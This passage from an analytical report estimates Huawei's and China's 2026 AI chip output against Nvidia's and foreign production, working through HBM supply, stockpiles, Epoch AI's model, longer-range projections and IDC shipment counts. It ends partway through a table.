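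Patel and colleagues also cite the 2025 trade talks as evidence that memory is the constraint. In those talks, China asked the US to relax its controls on HBM but did not ask for lithography machines or more access to TSMC. This is suggestive, but China may also have based its requests on what it thought the US would grant.

Grunewald's estimate of 7 million stacks gives a very different answer. With a packaging yield of 70%, the same calculation becomes:

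7,000,000 ÷ 8 × 0.70 = 612,500 910Cs

Grunewald's own result is slightly lower, at about 590,000. That is twice the SemiAnalysis figure, but the disagreement is larger than this suggests because only one of the two figures deducts packaging losses. The next table treats both supplies of memory the same way and compares the results with the institute's foreign total.

| HBM stacks | Packaging yield | Finished 910Cs | Ratio to foreign output |
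|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 million | 100% | 275,000 | 0.8% |
| 2.2 million | 70% | 192,500 | 0.6% |
| 7 million | 100% | 875,000 | 2.5% |
| 7 million | 70% | 612,500 | 1.8% |

Uncertainty about the packaging yield affects the result less than uncertainty about the number of stacks. Epoch AI assumes a yield of 80%. Industry sources told the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, that about 75% of 910Cs get through advanced packaging, according to TrendForce. The number of stacks changes the result by a factor of more than three, which determines whether China makes less than 1% or about 2% as much computing power as foreign companies.

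Timing could explain a gap of that size. Epoch AI uses SemiAnalysis's estimate that CXMT would raise its HBM production from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 in 2026. It assumes that CXMT reaches the higher rate in December, and it applies the five-month delay here too. If production rises steadily, roughly 100,000 wafers supply memory for chips made in 2026. Someone who took 30,000 as the monthly average for the year and ignored the delay would count 360,000. Epoch AI says its two timing assumptions together reduce its estimate of Huawei's output from Chinese-made HBM to a quarter of what it would otherwise be.

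The number of chips also depends on which chip Huawei makes. The Ascend 950DT uses four memory stacks instead of the 910C's eight, but they have to be faster. If CXMT's memory is good enough, 2.2 million stacks would supply 550,000 950DTs instead of 275,000 910Cs. That would double the number of chips but raise computing power by only a third, from 55,000 to 73,000 B300-equivalents, because each 950DT has two thirds of a 910C's TPP.

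### What CXMT had achieved by late 2026

There is no public count of the stacks CXMT made in 2026, but the reporting supports the lower estimates. At the end of August, The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reported that the company had begun to make small quantities of HBM3E, the type in Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Two months later, Reuters' *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026), citing two unnamed people familiar with the plans, reported that CXMT had sent samples to several Chinese chip designers and expected to start limited production by the end of the year. It also reported that CXMT's yields were only 20% to 30%, against about 70% at SK Hynix, and that in tests its HBM3E performed more like the previous generation, HBM3.

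Memory that CXMT starts making in November or December will go into finished chips in 2027, so this production line can contribute almost nothing to the 2026 total. If CXMT's yield rose to SK Hynix's 70%, it would get between two and three and a half times as much working memory from the same wafers.

Most of this is about HBM3E, while the forecasts of 2 million stacks allowed for the older HBM3. Downing (2026) covers both in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*, reporting on 25 November that no Chinese maker had HBM in volume yet. "In volume" is vague, and a journalist might reasonably not apply it to 2.2 million stacks, which would be 1.4% of the world's HBM in 2026 by the institute's figures. Seven million would be 4.5%, which is harder to reconcile with the report. Downing adds that Huawei ships HBM of its own without naming a supplier, so a count of CXMT's output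 may miss some of the memory in Huawei's chips.

Prices are also evidence of scarcity. Huawei, Cambricon and two smaller designers, MetaX and Iluvatar CoreX, raised their chip prices by 20% to 50% in 2026 as memory costs made it harder to increase output. Reuters' sources said that HBM from unofficial channels could cost several times the normal price. High prices might also reflect growing demand, so they don't establish how much HBM CXMT made. But if Chinese designers had received close to 7 million stacks, it would be odd for CXMT to start selling a product with a yield of 20%.

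### The stockpiles

In 2025 Huawei could make far more chips than CXMT's memory alone allowed because it had stocks of foreign parts. The United States announced its controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) on 2 December 2024 and required full compliance by 31 December. According to Patel and colleagues, Samsung sold China 7 million stacks between those dates, out of 11.4 million that it supplied directly. Other suppliers brought the total to 13 million, enough for 1.6 million 910Cs before packaging losses.

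SemiAnalysis thought that the foreign HBM would run out by the end of 2025. Epoch AI thinks that some was left. It assumes that 80% of the stacks went to Huawei, which used them in about 300,000 910Bs and 610,000 910Cs from late 2024 through 2025. A 910B takes four stacks, and with a packaging yield of 80% the calculation is:

Huawei's stock: 13 million × 0.8 = 10.4 million stacks

used by the end of 2025: (300,000 × 4 + 610,000 × 8) ÷ 0.8 = 7.6 million

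left for 2026: 2.8 million, or 280,000 finished 910Cs

The leftover memory would support as many chips as SemiAnalysis expected from CXMT's memory in all of 2026. But the result is a small difference between two large numbers, and the 80% share is an assumption. Huawei would have had enough left for 150,000 chips if it received 70% of the stacks, or 410,000 if it received 90%. Smuggled memory would add to any of these figures, but nobody outside the trade can measure well by how much.

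SemiAnalysis puts Huawei's stock of illicit TSMC dies at 2.9 million, the same figure the institute gives. CSIS's sources put it at over 2 million, which TrendForce reports is enough for a million 910Cs. Patel and colleagues expected the stock to last until about the middle of 2026.

By SemiAnalysis's figures, the TSMC dies could have been enough for nearly all the Ascend chips of 2024 and 2025. The 805,000 chips of 2025 contain about 1.46 million logic dies. The 507,000 chips that Huawei shipped in 2024 were mostly single-die 910Bs, so they contain somewhat over half a million. At a packaging yield of 80%, Huawei needed around 2.5 to 2.8 million dies over the two years. SemiAnalysis believes that SMIC made many of them, but the shipments alone don't require that.

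### The teardowns

Physical evidence on this point comes mainly from TechInsights (2025), an Ottawa company that takes chips apart to see who made the pieces. It had finished its first analyses of the 910C by 25 August. Bloomberg's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) reported in October that TechInsights had found the TSMC dies and Korean memory in multiple samples. GMX's *Huawei ‘powered top AI chips with tech from Samsung, TSMC’*, a summary of the Bloomberg story, identifies the memory as HBM2E, which is a generation older than the HBM3 that CXMT planned to make.

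A few samples cannot show what share of 910Cs contained foreign parts. Chips on sale by the summer of 2025 would probably have used stockpiled parts even if SMIC was already making dies for later chips. Still, the Institute for Progress noted in October 2025 that every known teardown of a Huawei AI chip had found foreign dies and memory.

The phone processor that Ahmad and Wagner examined is better evidence of what Chinese factories can do, since SMIC made its logic die. Its memory was ordinary phone memory, not HBM, and came from both South Korea and China. One version used Samsung's memory, while the samples with more memory used either Samsung's or CXMT's.

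### Which chips count as Chinese

Little of value in a 910C with a Taiwanese logic die and Korean memory is Chinese except the design. Whether to count it depends on the purpose of the comparison. The institute's foreign total counts chips by designer, and nearly all of those chips also contain Taiwanese dies and mostly Korean memory. A consistent comparison should therefore count every chip that Huawei designs, which SemiAnalysis puts at 805,000 for 2025.

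An estimate of what Chinese industry can produce under export controls should count only chips whose main parts come from China. For 2025, that is about 5,000 910Cs. For 2026, counting only chips made with CXMT's memory gives a ratio of 0.8%. Adding the 280,000 chips from Epoch AI's estimate of leftover Korean memory would double the ratio to 1.6%.

The institute's figures imply 2.4%, which seems to mix the two standards. It averages SemiAnalysis's forecast, which allows for almost no foreign HBM, with Bloomberg's, which would require far more memory than CXMT was expected to make. Tobin's sentence about what Chinese companies would "produce" fits either standard, but only a count of chips made from Chinese parts shows what Huawei can keep making after the stockpiles are gone.

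## The Epoch AI model of Huawei's 2026 output

Epoch AI's report gives the most detailed public estimate of Huawei's output since the Times article. Its median is 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. Epoch AI expects half of the 2026 output to be the Ascend 950PR, which probably needs no HBM and was in mass production by early 2026. Huawei's leading AI chips all needed HBM when SemiAnalysis published its forecast in September 2025. Epoch AI's report is undated, but Somala and Bye summarised it in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* on 24 September 2026, a week after Huawei presented new plans at its annual conference.

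### Four supplies of memory

Epoch AI starts from the supply of memory chips, as SemiAnalysis did, but it tracks four supplies separately and assigns each to a Huawei chip that can use it. The last column gives the output in H100-equivalents at 8-bit precision, counting a 950 as 0.51 of an H100 and a 910C as 0.76.

| Chip | Memory | Bandwidth per chip (terabytes per second) | Chips in 2026 | H100-equivalents |
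|---|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Not HBM | 1.6 | 750,000 | 379,000 |
| 910C | Korean HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 3.2 | 430,000 | 327,000 |
| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 4.0 | 240,000 | 121,000 |
| 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 4.0 | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | | 1,500,000 | 867,000 |

In Epoch AI's model, Huawei's stockpiled memory goes into the older 910C because it is mostly 16-gigabyte stacks of HBM2E, while each 950DT needs four faster stacks of at least 24 gigabytes. The stockpile left at the end of 2025 is enough for 280,000 910Cs. Epoch AI adds another 150,000 because it thinks some of the 910Cs made in 2025 used smuggled HBM, which left more of the stockpile for 2026.

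To estimate the smuggling, Epoch AI uses the published revenue of two distributors of Samsung memory. It assumes that revenue above their usual level came from selling restricted HBM to China, that the memory sold for $15 per gigabyte, and that Huawei got 80% of it. The 150,000 910Cs correspond to roughly $450 million of this excess revenue. Reuters' sources said in October that unofficial HBM could cost several times the normal price, and at $30 per gigabyte the same money would have bought half as much memory. Epoch AI calls this part of the model highly speculative.

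The Chinese HBM comes from CXMT and from XMC, a smaller memory maker. Epoch AI assumes that XMC makes a tenth as much HBM as CXMT, and that Huawei gets all of XMC's output and 75% of CXMT's. Making 240,000 950DTs takes 1.2 million stacks, at four stacks per chip and a packaging yield of 80%. That implies CXMT makes about 1.4 million stacks, well below the 2.2 million that SemiAnalysis forecast. Even this may be too many, because Downing reported in late November that no Chinese maker had HBM in volume. The 950DT was also not due until the fourth quarter, according to *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect* (Xu 2025), a keynote speech that set out Huawei's roadmap.

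Epoch AI takes half of its total directly from a reported production target instead of modeling it. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* reported that Huawei was aiming to make about 750,000 950PRs in 2026, with full-scale shipments in the second half of the year. Epoch AI also points out that its total matches a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million Ascends, but the two figures are not independent if both are based on Huawei's plans.

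Huawei's revenue provides a rough check on Epoch AI's estimates. Tom's Hardware reported that Huawei expected $12 billion from AI chips in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025. Dividing these figures by Epoch AI's chip estimates gives an average of about $9,400 per chip in 2025 and $8,000 in 2026. A fall in the average price would be surprising in a year when Huawei was raising its prices, although the 950PR's cheaper memory might explain it. At the 2025 average, $12 billion would buy 1.28 million chips. But the revenue projection was based on orders received by the spring, so later orders could have raised it, and it may not include chips that Huawei keeps for its own cloud service.

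Xu also said in September 2025 that Huawei had installed more than 300 SuperPoDs built from 910Cs, with up to 384 chips each. A year later Huawei put the number at over 1,000, according to *华为全联接大会2026启幕* (2026) from the Chinese financial news site 财经网. The increase of about 700 systems accounts for up to 269,000 910Cs in twelve months. This is compatible with 430,000 for 2026 if the rest went into smaller systems, but it doesn't confirm that figure.

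Weak demand is unlikely to have limited Huawei's output. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) notes that Huawei admitted at its September conference that supply could not keep up with demand.

### A chip without HBM

The memory limit in the earlier forecasts doesn't apply to a 950PR without HBM. Its memory is probably close to LPDDR, a cheaper kind that CXMT was already making in large quantities. Huawei can therefore build 950PRs until it runs out of logic dies or packaging, and keep its HBM for the 950DT, which uses the same logic dies.

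Other sources describe the 950PR's memory as HBM. Xu called it a "low-cost HBM" of Huawei's own design. Shan and Patel tested a 950PR in October and listed its 128 gigabytes of memory as HBM in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (2026). Huawei's monitoring software uses the same label. Epoch AI bases its contrary view partly on a purported photograph of the chip, in which the memory modules sit too far from the logic dies for the short, dense wiring that HBM requires. It also allows that CXMT may have designed an intermediate type of memory for Huawei.

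The quantities support Epoch AI's reading. Huawei would need 96 million gigabytes of memory to make 750,000 of its 950PR chips, at 128 gigabytes each. SemiAnalysis expected CXMT to make 2.2 million HBM stacks in 2026, which would hold 53 million gigabytes, and other Chinese designers want some of those stacks. So either the 950PR uses memory that is much easier to make than standard HBM, whatever Huawei calls it, or Huawei will make far fewer than 750,000.

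Logic dies are the next possible limit. The 1.07 million 950s of both kinds contain 2.14 million dies, so Huawei needs about 2.7 million good dies if it loses a fifth in packaging. If SMIC's yield is 12.5% on dies as large as the 910C's, the same defect density would give a yield of 29% on the 950's smaller dies, or about 41 good dies per wafer. Huawei would then need about 65,000 wafers. SemiAnalysis attributes 45,000 wafers a month to SMIC's advanced lines at the end of 2025, and the 950s would take 12% of a year's output at that rate. The 910Cs would take another 20% of that output if Huawei had no TSMC dies left. SMIC could supply both, though the 950 uses SMIC's newer N+3 process, which may have more defects.

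Production time limits Huawei's 2026 output more than capacity does. JP Morgan estimates, according to Tom's Hardware, that SMIC's wafers take around eight months to become packaged Ascends, compared with about three months for similar processes at TSMC. If this is right, a 950PR finished in December 2026 comes from a wafer that SMIC started in April, and production lines that opened after April add nothing to the year's total.

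Because it does without HBM, a 950PR has a memory bandwidth of only 1.6 terabytes per second, half that of a 910C and a fifth that of a B300. A language model first processes its prompt, a stage called prefill, and then generates its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, a stage called decode. Low bandwidth slows decode more, because the chip has to fetch the model's parameters again for every new token. In prefill, the chip fetches them once and applies them to thousands of tokens together, so its speed is limited by arithmetic instead.

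Suppose a chip holds 100 gigabytes of parameters and uses all of them for each token. A 950PR can read them 16 times a second, a 950DT 40 times and a B300 80 times. Each pass can serve many users but gives each of them at most one token. Huawei therefore sells the 950PR for prefill and recommendation systems, and the 950DT for decode and training. Epoch AI finds the 950PR closer to Nvidia's RTX Pro 6000 Blackwell than to the B300, because the RTX has the same bandwidth and FP4 speed.

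### A quarter of the chips, under 4% of the computing power

Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make 5.9 million chips in 2026, so Huawei's 1.5 million are a quarter as many. The comparison changes once the chips are in H100-equivalents:

Huawei: 880,000 ÷ 1.5 million = 0.59 per chip

Nvidia: 23 million ÷ 5.9 million = 3.9 per chip

ratio of totals: 880,000 ÷ 23 million = 3.8%

The 880,000 is Epoch AI's own total, which is slightly above the 867,000 in the table because Epoch AI rates the 910C a little higher. Even at the extremes of Epoch AI's confidence intervals, Huawei's output is at most 6% of Nvidia's.

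Somala and Bye attribute the gap to Huawei making a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, each with a seventh of the performance. The figure of a seventh compares an Ascend 950 with a B300 at FP4. The totals are based on 8-bit performance, at which a B300 is only 4.5 times as fast as a 950. They still imply that the average Nvidia chip is almost seven times as fast as the average Huawei chip, because Nvidia's output also includes Rubins, which are much faster than B300s.

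The 880,000 figure may overstate Huawei's output. It counts every 950 at the advertised speed, but Shan and Patel found that only a fraction of the logic dies and memory stacks meet the target specification. Huawei sells the rest in weaker versions, pairing slower memory with dies that have fewer working cores. Nobody outside the company knows how many chips of each version it makes. The measure also counts a 950PR as equal to a 950DT, which is reasonable for prefill but wrong for decode.

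### With Chinese HBM alone

Only 240,000 of the 1.5 million chips use HBM made in China. They amount to about 121,000 H100-equivalents, and Nvidia's output is nearly 200 times that. Epoch AI splits the gap into the amount of memory each company has and the computing power it builds around each gigabyte:

73 times as much usable HBM × 2.7 times as much computing power per gigabyte = 197

At 96 gigabytes each, the 950DTs hold 23 million gigabytes of HBM. Nvidia's HBM, at 73 times as much, comes to 1.7 billion gigabytes, or about 285 for each of its 5.9 million chips. Most of the difference comes from Nvidia having 25 times as many chips, and the rest from each chip having three times as much memory. "Usable" means after losses, so the figure combines the number of memory wafers that each company's suppliers devote to HBM with the share that ends up in working chips.

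Assuming 96 gigabytes per chip favours Huawei. Huawei lists the 950DT with either 96 or 144 gigabytes, and the same bandwidth for both. Epoch AI thinks the smaller version has four stacks of eight memory dies each instead of twelve. CXMT is more likely to be able to mass-produce the eight-die stacks. A 144-gigabyte chip with one dead stack would have 108 gigabytes and less bandwidth, so the 96-gigabyte version is probably not a defective 144-gigabyte chip. If Huawei made only the larger version, the same memory would supply 160,000 chips.

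The gap shrinks from nearly 200 times to 71 when measured by memory bandwidth, and Huawei's share rises from 0.5% to 1.4%. A stack's bandwidth depends on its connections to the logic die, not on its height, so a chip with short stacks has a lot of bandwidth for its memory capacity. The 950DT has slightly more bandwidth per gigabyte than Nvidia's average chip. The shortage of HBM accounts for almost all of the remaining gap.

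Epoch AI does not publish a bandwidth comparison for all of Huawei's chips, but one can be calculated from the same figures. The 240,000 950DTs have a combined bandwidth of 960,000 terabytes per second, and Nvidia's chips have 71 times that, so Nvidia's total is 68 million. Huawei's 1.5 million chips have a total of 3.9 million, which is 5.7% of Nvidia's, compared with 3.8% for arithmetic performance. The percentage is higher for bandwidth because of the 910Cs and 950DTs. The 950PRs are half of Huawei's chips but have less than a third of the bandwidth.

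### From 3.8% to the published 2%

Fist compared all Chinese companies with all foreign ones, while Epoch AI compares only Huawei with Nvidia. Matching Fist's comparison therefore requires adding the other Chinese companies to Huawei's side and the other foreign companies to Nvidia's. Epoch AI attributes 80% of Chinese AI computing power to Huawei, so the other Chinese designers would add a quarter to Huawei's output. Under Bernstein's estimate for 2025, which the Institute for Progress used, they would add a half. A quarter could be too low for 2026 because Cambricon was growing quickly. Deng (2026), in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market*, named it alongside Huawei as a leader of the Chinese advance in AI servers.

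For the foreign side, the institute's figure of 63% for Nvidia's share of TSMC's advanced packaging can again stand in for its share of foreign computing power:

foreign output: 23 million ÷ 0.63 = 36.5 million H100-equivalents

Chinese output: 880,000 × 1.25 to 1.5 = 1.10 to 1.32 million

ratio: 3.0% to 3.6%

The 63% share is no more certain here than before, and a 55% share would lower the ratio to 2.6–3.2%. Adding a quarter to a half for other Chinese designers is safer here than in the institute's calculation, because Epoch AI has already set aside a quarter of CXMT's HBM and a fifth of the stockpile for them.

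Much of the remaining difference from the institute's 2.4% is a matter of number format. Epoch AI compares chips at 8 bits, whereas the institute used TPP, which gives Nvidia full credit for FP4. Converting Epoch AI's totals to TPP requires the mix of Nvidia's chips. The 68 million terabytes per second work out at 11.5 per chip. A B300 has 8 and a Rubin 22, so if Nvidia makes only those two, about a quarter of its chips are Rubins. A Rubin performs 35,000 trillion operations per second at FP4, which is a TPP of 140,000. With Epoch AI's lower TPP of 54,000 for the B300:

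Nvidia: 5.9 million × (¾ × 54,000 + ¼ × 140,000) = 445 billion

Huawei: 1.07 million × 8,000 + 430,000 × 12,000 = 13.7 billion

On this scale, Huawei's output is 3.1% of Nvidia's. The ratio for all companies is 2.4% to 2.9%, and would be somewhat higher if the non-Nvidia chips gained less from FP4.

The institute's ratio is thus at the bottom of the range that Epoch AI's model gives in the same unit, but its production totals are much lower. Epoch AI's figures imply 290,000 to 340,000 B300-equivalents from Chinese companies, compared with the institute's 167,000, and about 11.8 million from foreign companies, compared with 6.89 million. Huawei found a way around part of its memory shortage, and Nvidia's production grew faster than the institute had assumed. A forecaster who had foreseen Huawei's 950PR but not Nvidia's faster growth would have put the ratio above 4%.

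The next table shows the effect of changing one part of Epoch AI's model at a time, with all chips compared at 8-bit precision. The right-hand column includes the same additions for other designers as before.

| Case | Huawei's output as a share of Nvidia's | Chinese output as a share of foreign output |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's median | 3.8% | 3.0–3.6% |
| No smuggled HBM in 2025 or 2026 | 3.2% | 2.5–3.0% |
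| No 950DTs until 2027 | 3.1% | 2.5–3.0% |
| Half as many 950PRs | 3.0% | 2.4–2.8% |
| No 950PRs | 2.2% | 1.7–2.1% |
| Only chips with Chinese HBM | 0.5% | 0.4–0.5% |
| Top of Epoch AI's confidence intervals | 6% | 4.7–5.7% |

The assumption about the 950PR affects the estimate more than any other. The 950PR's computing power is also the hardest to compare with a B300's, and the number of 950PRs comes from a production target. A count of only the chips suitable for training large models could reasonably leave it out, which would give about 2%.

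### Why the share falls while output grows

A country's share depends on how fast everyone else is growing:

next year's share = this year's share × Huawei's growth ÷ Nvidia's growth

Huawei makes nearly twice as many chips in 2026 as in 2025, but its total computing power grows more slowly because most of the new chips are 950s, each with only two thirds of the computing power of a 910C. If 610,000 of the 800,000 Ascends made in 2025 were 910Cs and the rest were 910Bs with half the speed, Huawei's computing power grows by a little over 60%. Nvidia sold 4.5 million chips in 2025, and none was faster at 8 bits than a B300, so together they came to at most 10.2 million H100-equivalents. Measured in H100-equivalents, Nvidia's output at least doubles in 2026, and Huawei's share falls from 5% or more to 3.8%.

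TrendForce reported a similar decline under assumptions intended to be very optimistic. If Huawei made 800,000 chips in 2025, two million in 2026 and four million in 2027, its computing power would drop from 5% of Nvidia's to 4% and then 2%. Emberson found in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the total computing capacity of all major designers' chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. When the total stock grows at a steady rate, annual production grows at the same rate. Chinese companies would therefore have to more than triple their output every year to keep a constant share.

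This also makes the 2% a poor measure of how Chinese factories are doing. The ratio would be the same whether Chinese and foreign production both stayed flat or both tripled.

### Projections to 2028 and 2030

For later years, Epoch AI models only chips with Chinese HBM, because it expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. It uses SemiAnalysis's estimates that CXMT will devote 30,000 wafers a month to HBM by the end of 2026, 55,000 by the end of 2027 and 100,000 by the end of 2028. It assumes Huawei's share of CXMT's HBM will fall to 65% by 2028 as other Chinese designers compete for it. In this model, Huawei's output reaches about a million H100-equivalents in 2028, roughly eight times what Chinese HBM supports in 2026. Nvidia's output also grows, to nearly 100 million, so Huawei's share only doubles, from 0.5% to 1%.

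| Nvidia's advantage over Huawei with Chinese HBM alone | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73 times | 11 times |
| Computing power per gigabyte | 2.7 times | 9 times |
| Total computing power | nearly 200 times | about 100 times |
| Bandwidth per gigabyte | 0.96 times | 2.9 times |
| Total bandwidth | 71 times | 32 times |

The shortage of high-bandwidth memory explains most of the gap in 2026. By 2028 the weakness of Huawei's chips matters almost as much, because the shortage eases while Nvidia moves on to Rubin Ultra, the successor to Rubin. SMIC can do little to make Huawei's chips stronger. Epoch AI expects SMIC's next process to raise transistor density by only 20%, and TSMC's best process to stay about twice as dense as SMIC's through 2030. Huawei could put less memory and more logic on each chip, but then it would need more wafers from SMIC.

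The 2028 figures are much less certain than those for 2026. Reports of the Rubin Ultra's memory range from 192 gigabytes to a terabyte, and Epoch AI uses 256 gigabytes. The chip's FP4 speed could be one to two times Rubin's. Even at the extremes of the confidence intervals, the gap in total computing power stays above 20 times.

Huawei's new roadmap, announced in September, complicates the comparison. Somala and Bye report that Huawei now aims for a sevenfold gain in performance over two generations, whereas the roadmap in Xu's speech had computing power doubling each generation. The improvement comes mainly from low-bit formats. Shilov (2026) reported in *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs* that the Ascend 960PR, due in the third quarter of 2027, would be twice as fast at FP4 as expected. This kind of gain appears in a count by TPP but not in a count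 at 8 bits.

Huawei's Ascend 960DT is now due earlier, in the first quarter of 2027, but this may do little for the company's total output as long as HBM is scarce. *刚刚，华为昇腾960超节点提前登场* (李, 2026) reports that the chip performs 2,000 trillion operations per second at FP8, twice as many as a 950DT. But it also needs more memory. According to 财经网, a system of 4,096 Ascend 960s has up to a petabyte of HBM, or around 250 gigabytes per chip. That is enough for 2.6 of the 950DTs, which have 96 gigabytes each and would together be faster than one 960DT. With a fixed supply of HBM, switching to fully equipped 960DTs would lower Huawei's total computing power by about a quarter. Buyers would still gain, since they could do the same work with fewer chips and fewer connections between them.

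Smuggling could change the projection more than the new roadmap does. Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM in 2028 as it got from Chinese makers, its output would still be only 11% of Nvidia's. The smuggled HBM would cost over $40 billion even at $15 per gigabyte, which Epoch AI considers implausible. Huawei could also use cheaper memory like the 950PR's, but nothing in its roadmap through 2029 suggests that it will rely on this.

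Epoch AI's calculation for 2030 is rough and uses deliberately generous assumptions. If Chinese factories process 2 million memory wafers a month by the end of that year and devote 30% of them to HBM, they will have 18 times as much HBM capacity as at the end of 2026. Other estimates put China's total memory capacity at 1.4 million wafers. Epoch AI also guesses the speed and memory of the Ascend 980, because Huawei has published no specifications for it. The result is 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, or 12% to 18% of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

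That percentage is based on Nvidia's output staying flat for two years. If Nvidia's output instead keeps growing at the rate Epoch AI expects from 2026 to 2028, it will pass 400 million H100-equivalents in 2030, and Huawei's share will be 3% to 4%.

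## The IDC shipment count for the first half of 2026

The market research firm IDC counts deliveries, whereas the estimates so far start from parts, factory capacity or company targets. In a report that Reuters described on 13 October 2026, IDC found that suppliers had shipped 2.008 million AI accelerators to data centres in China from January to June. Nvidia shipped 678,000 of them, 44% fewer than a year earlier, and Huawei shipped 572,000, according to TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). Huawei had shipped just over 300,000 in the same months of 2025, and AdValorem's *1‑Quarter Shift* (2026) puts the increase at 86%.

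东方财富网's *华为AI芯片中国市场出货量逼近英伟达* (2026) reports that, among the smaller suppliers, Alibaba's chip design arm T-Head shipped 133,000 chips, and Cambricon, Baidu's Kunlunxin, Hygon and Moore Threads each shipped between 50,000 and 100,000. In the table, "about" marks numbers calculated from IDC's rounded percentages. The 2025 shares come from Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*.

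| Supplier | Chips shipped in China, January to June 2026 | Share | Share in all of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 678,000 | 34% | 55% |
| Huawei | 572,000 | 28% | 20% |
| T-Head | 133,000 | 7% | 7% |
| Cambricon | about 100,000 | 5% | 3% |
| Kunlunxin | about 80,000 | 4% | 3% |
| Hygon | about 60,000 | 3% | 2% |
| All others | about 385,000 | 19% | 10% |
| Total | 2,008,000 | 100% | 100% (4 million chips) |

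The 2025 breakdown probably comes from IDC, although Tom's Hardware credits it to TrendForce. The Chinese suppliers in it together account for 41%, the same share that Khaleej Times' *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of of local market* (2026) attributes to IDC.

The Chinese companies with published figures, including Moore Threads, shipped at least half of the chips in the first half of 2026. The "others" also include AMD, which is American, so the Chinese share is between 50% and 66%. In July, *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, 2026) had put the Chinese share above half.

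The smaller suppliers' figures may be unreliable. IDC splits the market into GPUs, the general-purpose parallel processors that Nvidia sells, and other accelerators, such as Huawei's Ascends. According to Radar Digital's *Nvidia falls to 34% in China and Huawei reaches 28%* (2026), other accelerators outsold GPUs by 1.016 million to 991,000, and Huawei, T-Head, Kunlunxin and Cambricon supplied 95% of the other accelerators. In the table, those four companies supplied only about 885,000 chips, or 87%. Either one of the percentages is wrong or the categories differ.

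It is also unclear which products make up Nvidia's 678,000 chips. 凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026) notes that IDC does not list them or say whether they include the B200 and B300. Tom's Hardware says Nvidia officially shipped no new accelerators to Chinese clients in those six months, and that its chief executive, Jensen Huang, put its market share at zero in May. Some H200s had reached Chinese customers by October under the American licences, but 东方财富网 reports that they brought in less than 1% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue. The Institute for Progress put Nvidia's revenue from data-centre computing products at $154.7 billion for the whole previous fiscal year. One percent of that would be about $2,300 for each of the 678,000 chips, while a Blackwell cost about $46,000. H200s can therefore be only a small part of the total, and the rest may be weaker models, resold chips or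 smuggled ones.

Any comparison of computing power inside China depends on which chips Nvidia shipped. Its 678,000 chips would amount to fewer than 30,000 B300-equivalents if all were H20s, the weakened version for China, and to 678,000 if all were B300s. Huawei's 572,000 chips were worth roughly 76,000 to 114,000. Nvidia may therefore have supplied anywhere from a quarter as much computing power as Huawei to nearly nine times as much. Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, told reporters in September that Nvidia's share was hard to count but that, based on the data Huawei could gather, Ascend had probably passed it.

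### Half the home market, a few percent of the world

A Chinese share of 50% to 66% sounds incompatible with an estimate of 2%, but the two have different denominators:

home share = Chinese chips sold in China ÷ all chips sold in China

February estimate = computing power from Chinese companies ÷ computing power from foreign companies

Foreign chips that go to customers in the United States, Europe or the Gulf count in the second denominator but not in the first. If foreign companies stopped selling to China, the home share would rise to 100% without any increase in Chinese production, and the second ratio would not change.

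Huawei's share of the market rose from 16% in the first half of 2025 to 28% a year later, partly because Nvidia shipped fewer chips. IDC's growth rates imply that the whole market was about 1.9 million chips in the first half of 2025. If Nvidia's shipments had not fallen, Huawei's 572,000 chips in the first half of 2026 would have been 22.5% of the market. Huawei's own growth therefore accounts for about half of the rise in its share, and the fall in Nvidia's shipments accounts for the other half.

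IDC also counts each accelerator as one, whatever its speed. DIGITIMES's *China high-end AI accelerator market 2026* (2026) counts chips too, but it includes Chinese vendors' share of the global market, so it shows the effect of changing the denominator without changing the unit. It forecasts that Huawei will take more than half of the domestic market in 2026, and that Chinese vendors will ship 2.123 million high-end accelerators, about 13% of the global market. The 13% share implies a world total of about 16.3 million chips, or about 15 Chinese chips for every 100 foreign ones.

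To turn this into computing power, one can use the average chip in Epoch AI's model of Huawei's output, which is worth 0.15 of a B300 by TPP:

2.123 million × 0.152 = 323,000 B300-equivalents

323,000 ÷ 11.8 million = 2.7%

Epoch AI's figures imply the foreign output of 11.8 million. The same shipments can therefore be more than half of the Chinese market, 13% of the world's chips and less than 3% of its computing power. DIGITIMES attributes the low global share to poor yields at advanced Chinese factories, an unstable supply of HBM and developers' dependence on Nvidia's CUDA software.

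The Chinese market may also be growing more slowly than the world's. IDC projects that accelerator shipments to China will rise 19% in 2026. In January, TrendForce's *China's CSPs and OEMs likely to Actively Procure H200* (2026) forecast growth of more than 28% in AI servers worldwide. Servers and accelerators are different units, but if both forecasts are about right, a supplier that sells only in China could keep its share of the Chinese market while its global share falls.

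### Huawei's shipments against the February estimate

The Institute for Progress relied on two forecasts for Huawei in 2026: 62,000 B300-equivalents from SemiAnalysis and 160,000 from Bloomberg. IDC's first-half count provides a check on both, but the result depends on which Ascend models Huawei shipped. The table converts the 572,000 chips to B300-equivalents under four assumptions about the mix, then doubles each result to estimate the full year.

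| Huawei's chips | B300-equivalents per chip | January to June 2026 | Doubled for the full year |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 910B | 0.10 | 57,000 | 114,000 |
| All 950 | 0.13 | 76,000 | 153,000 |
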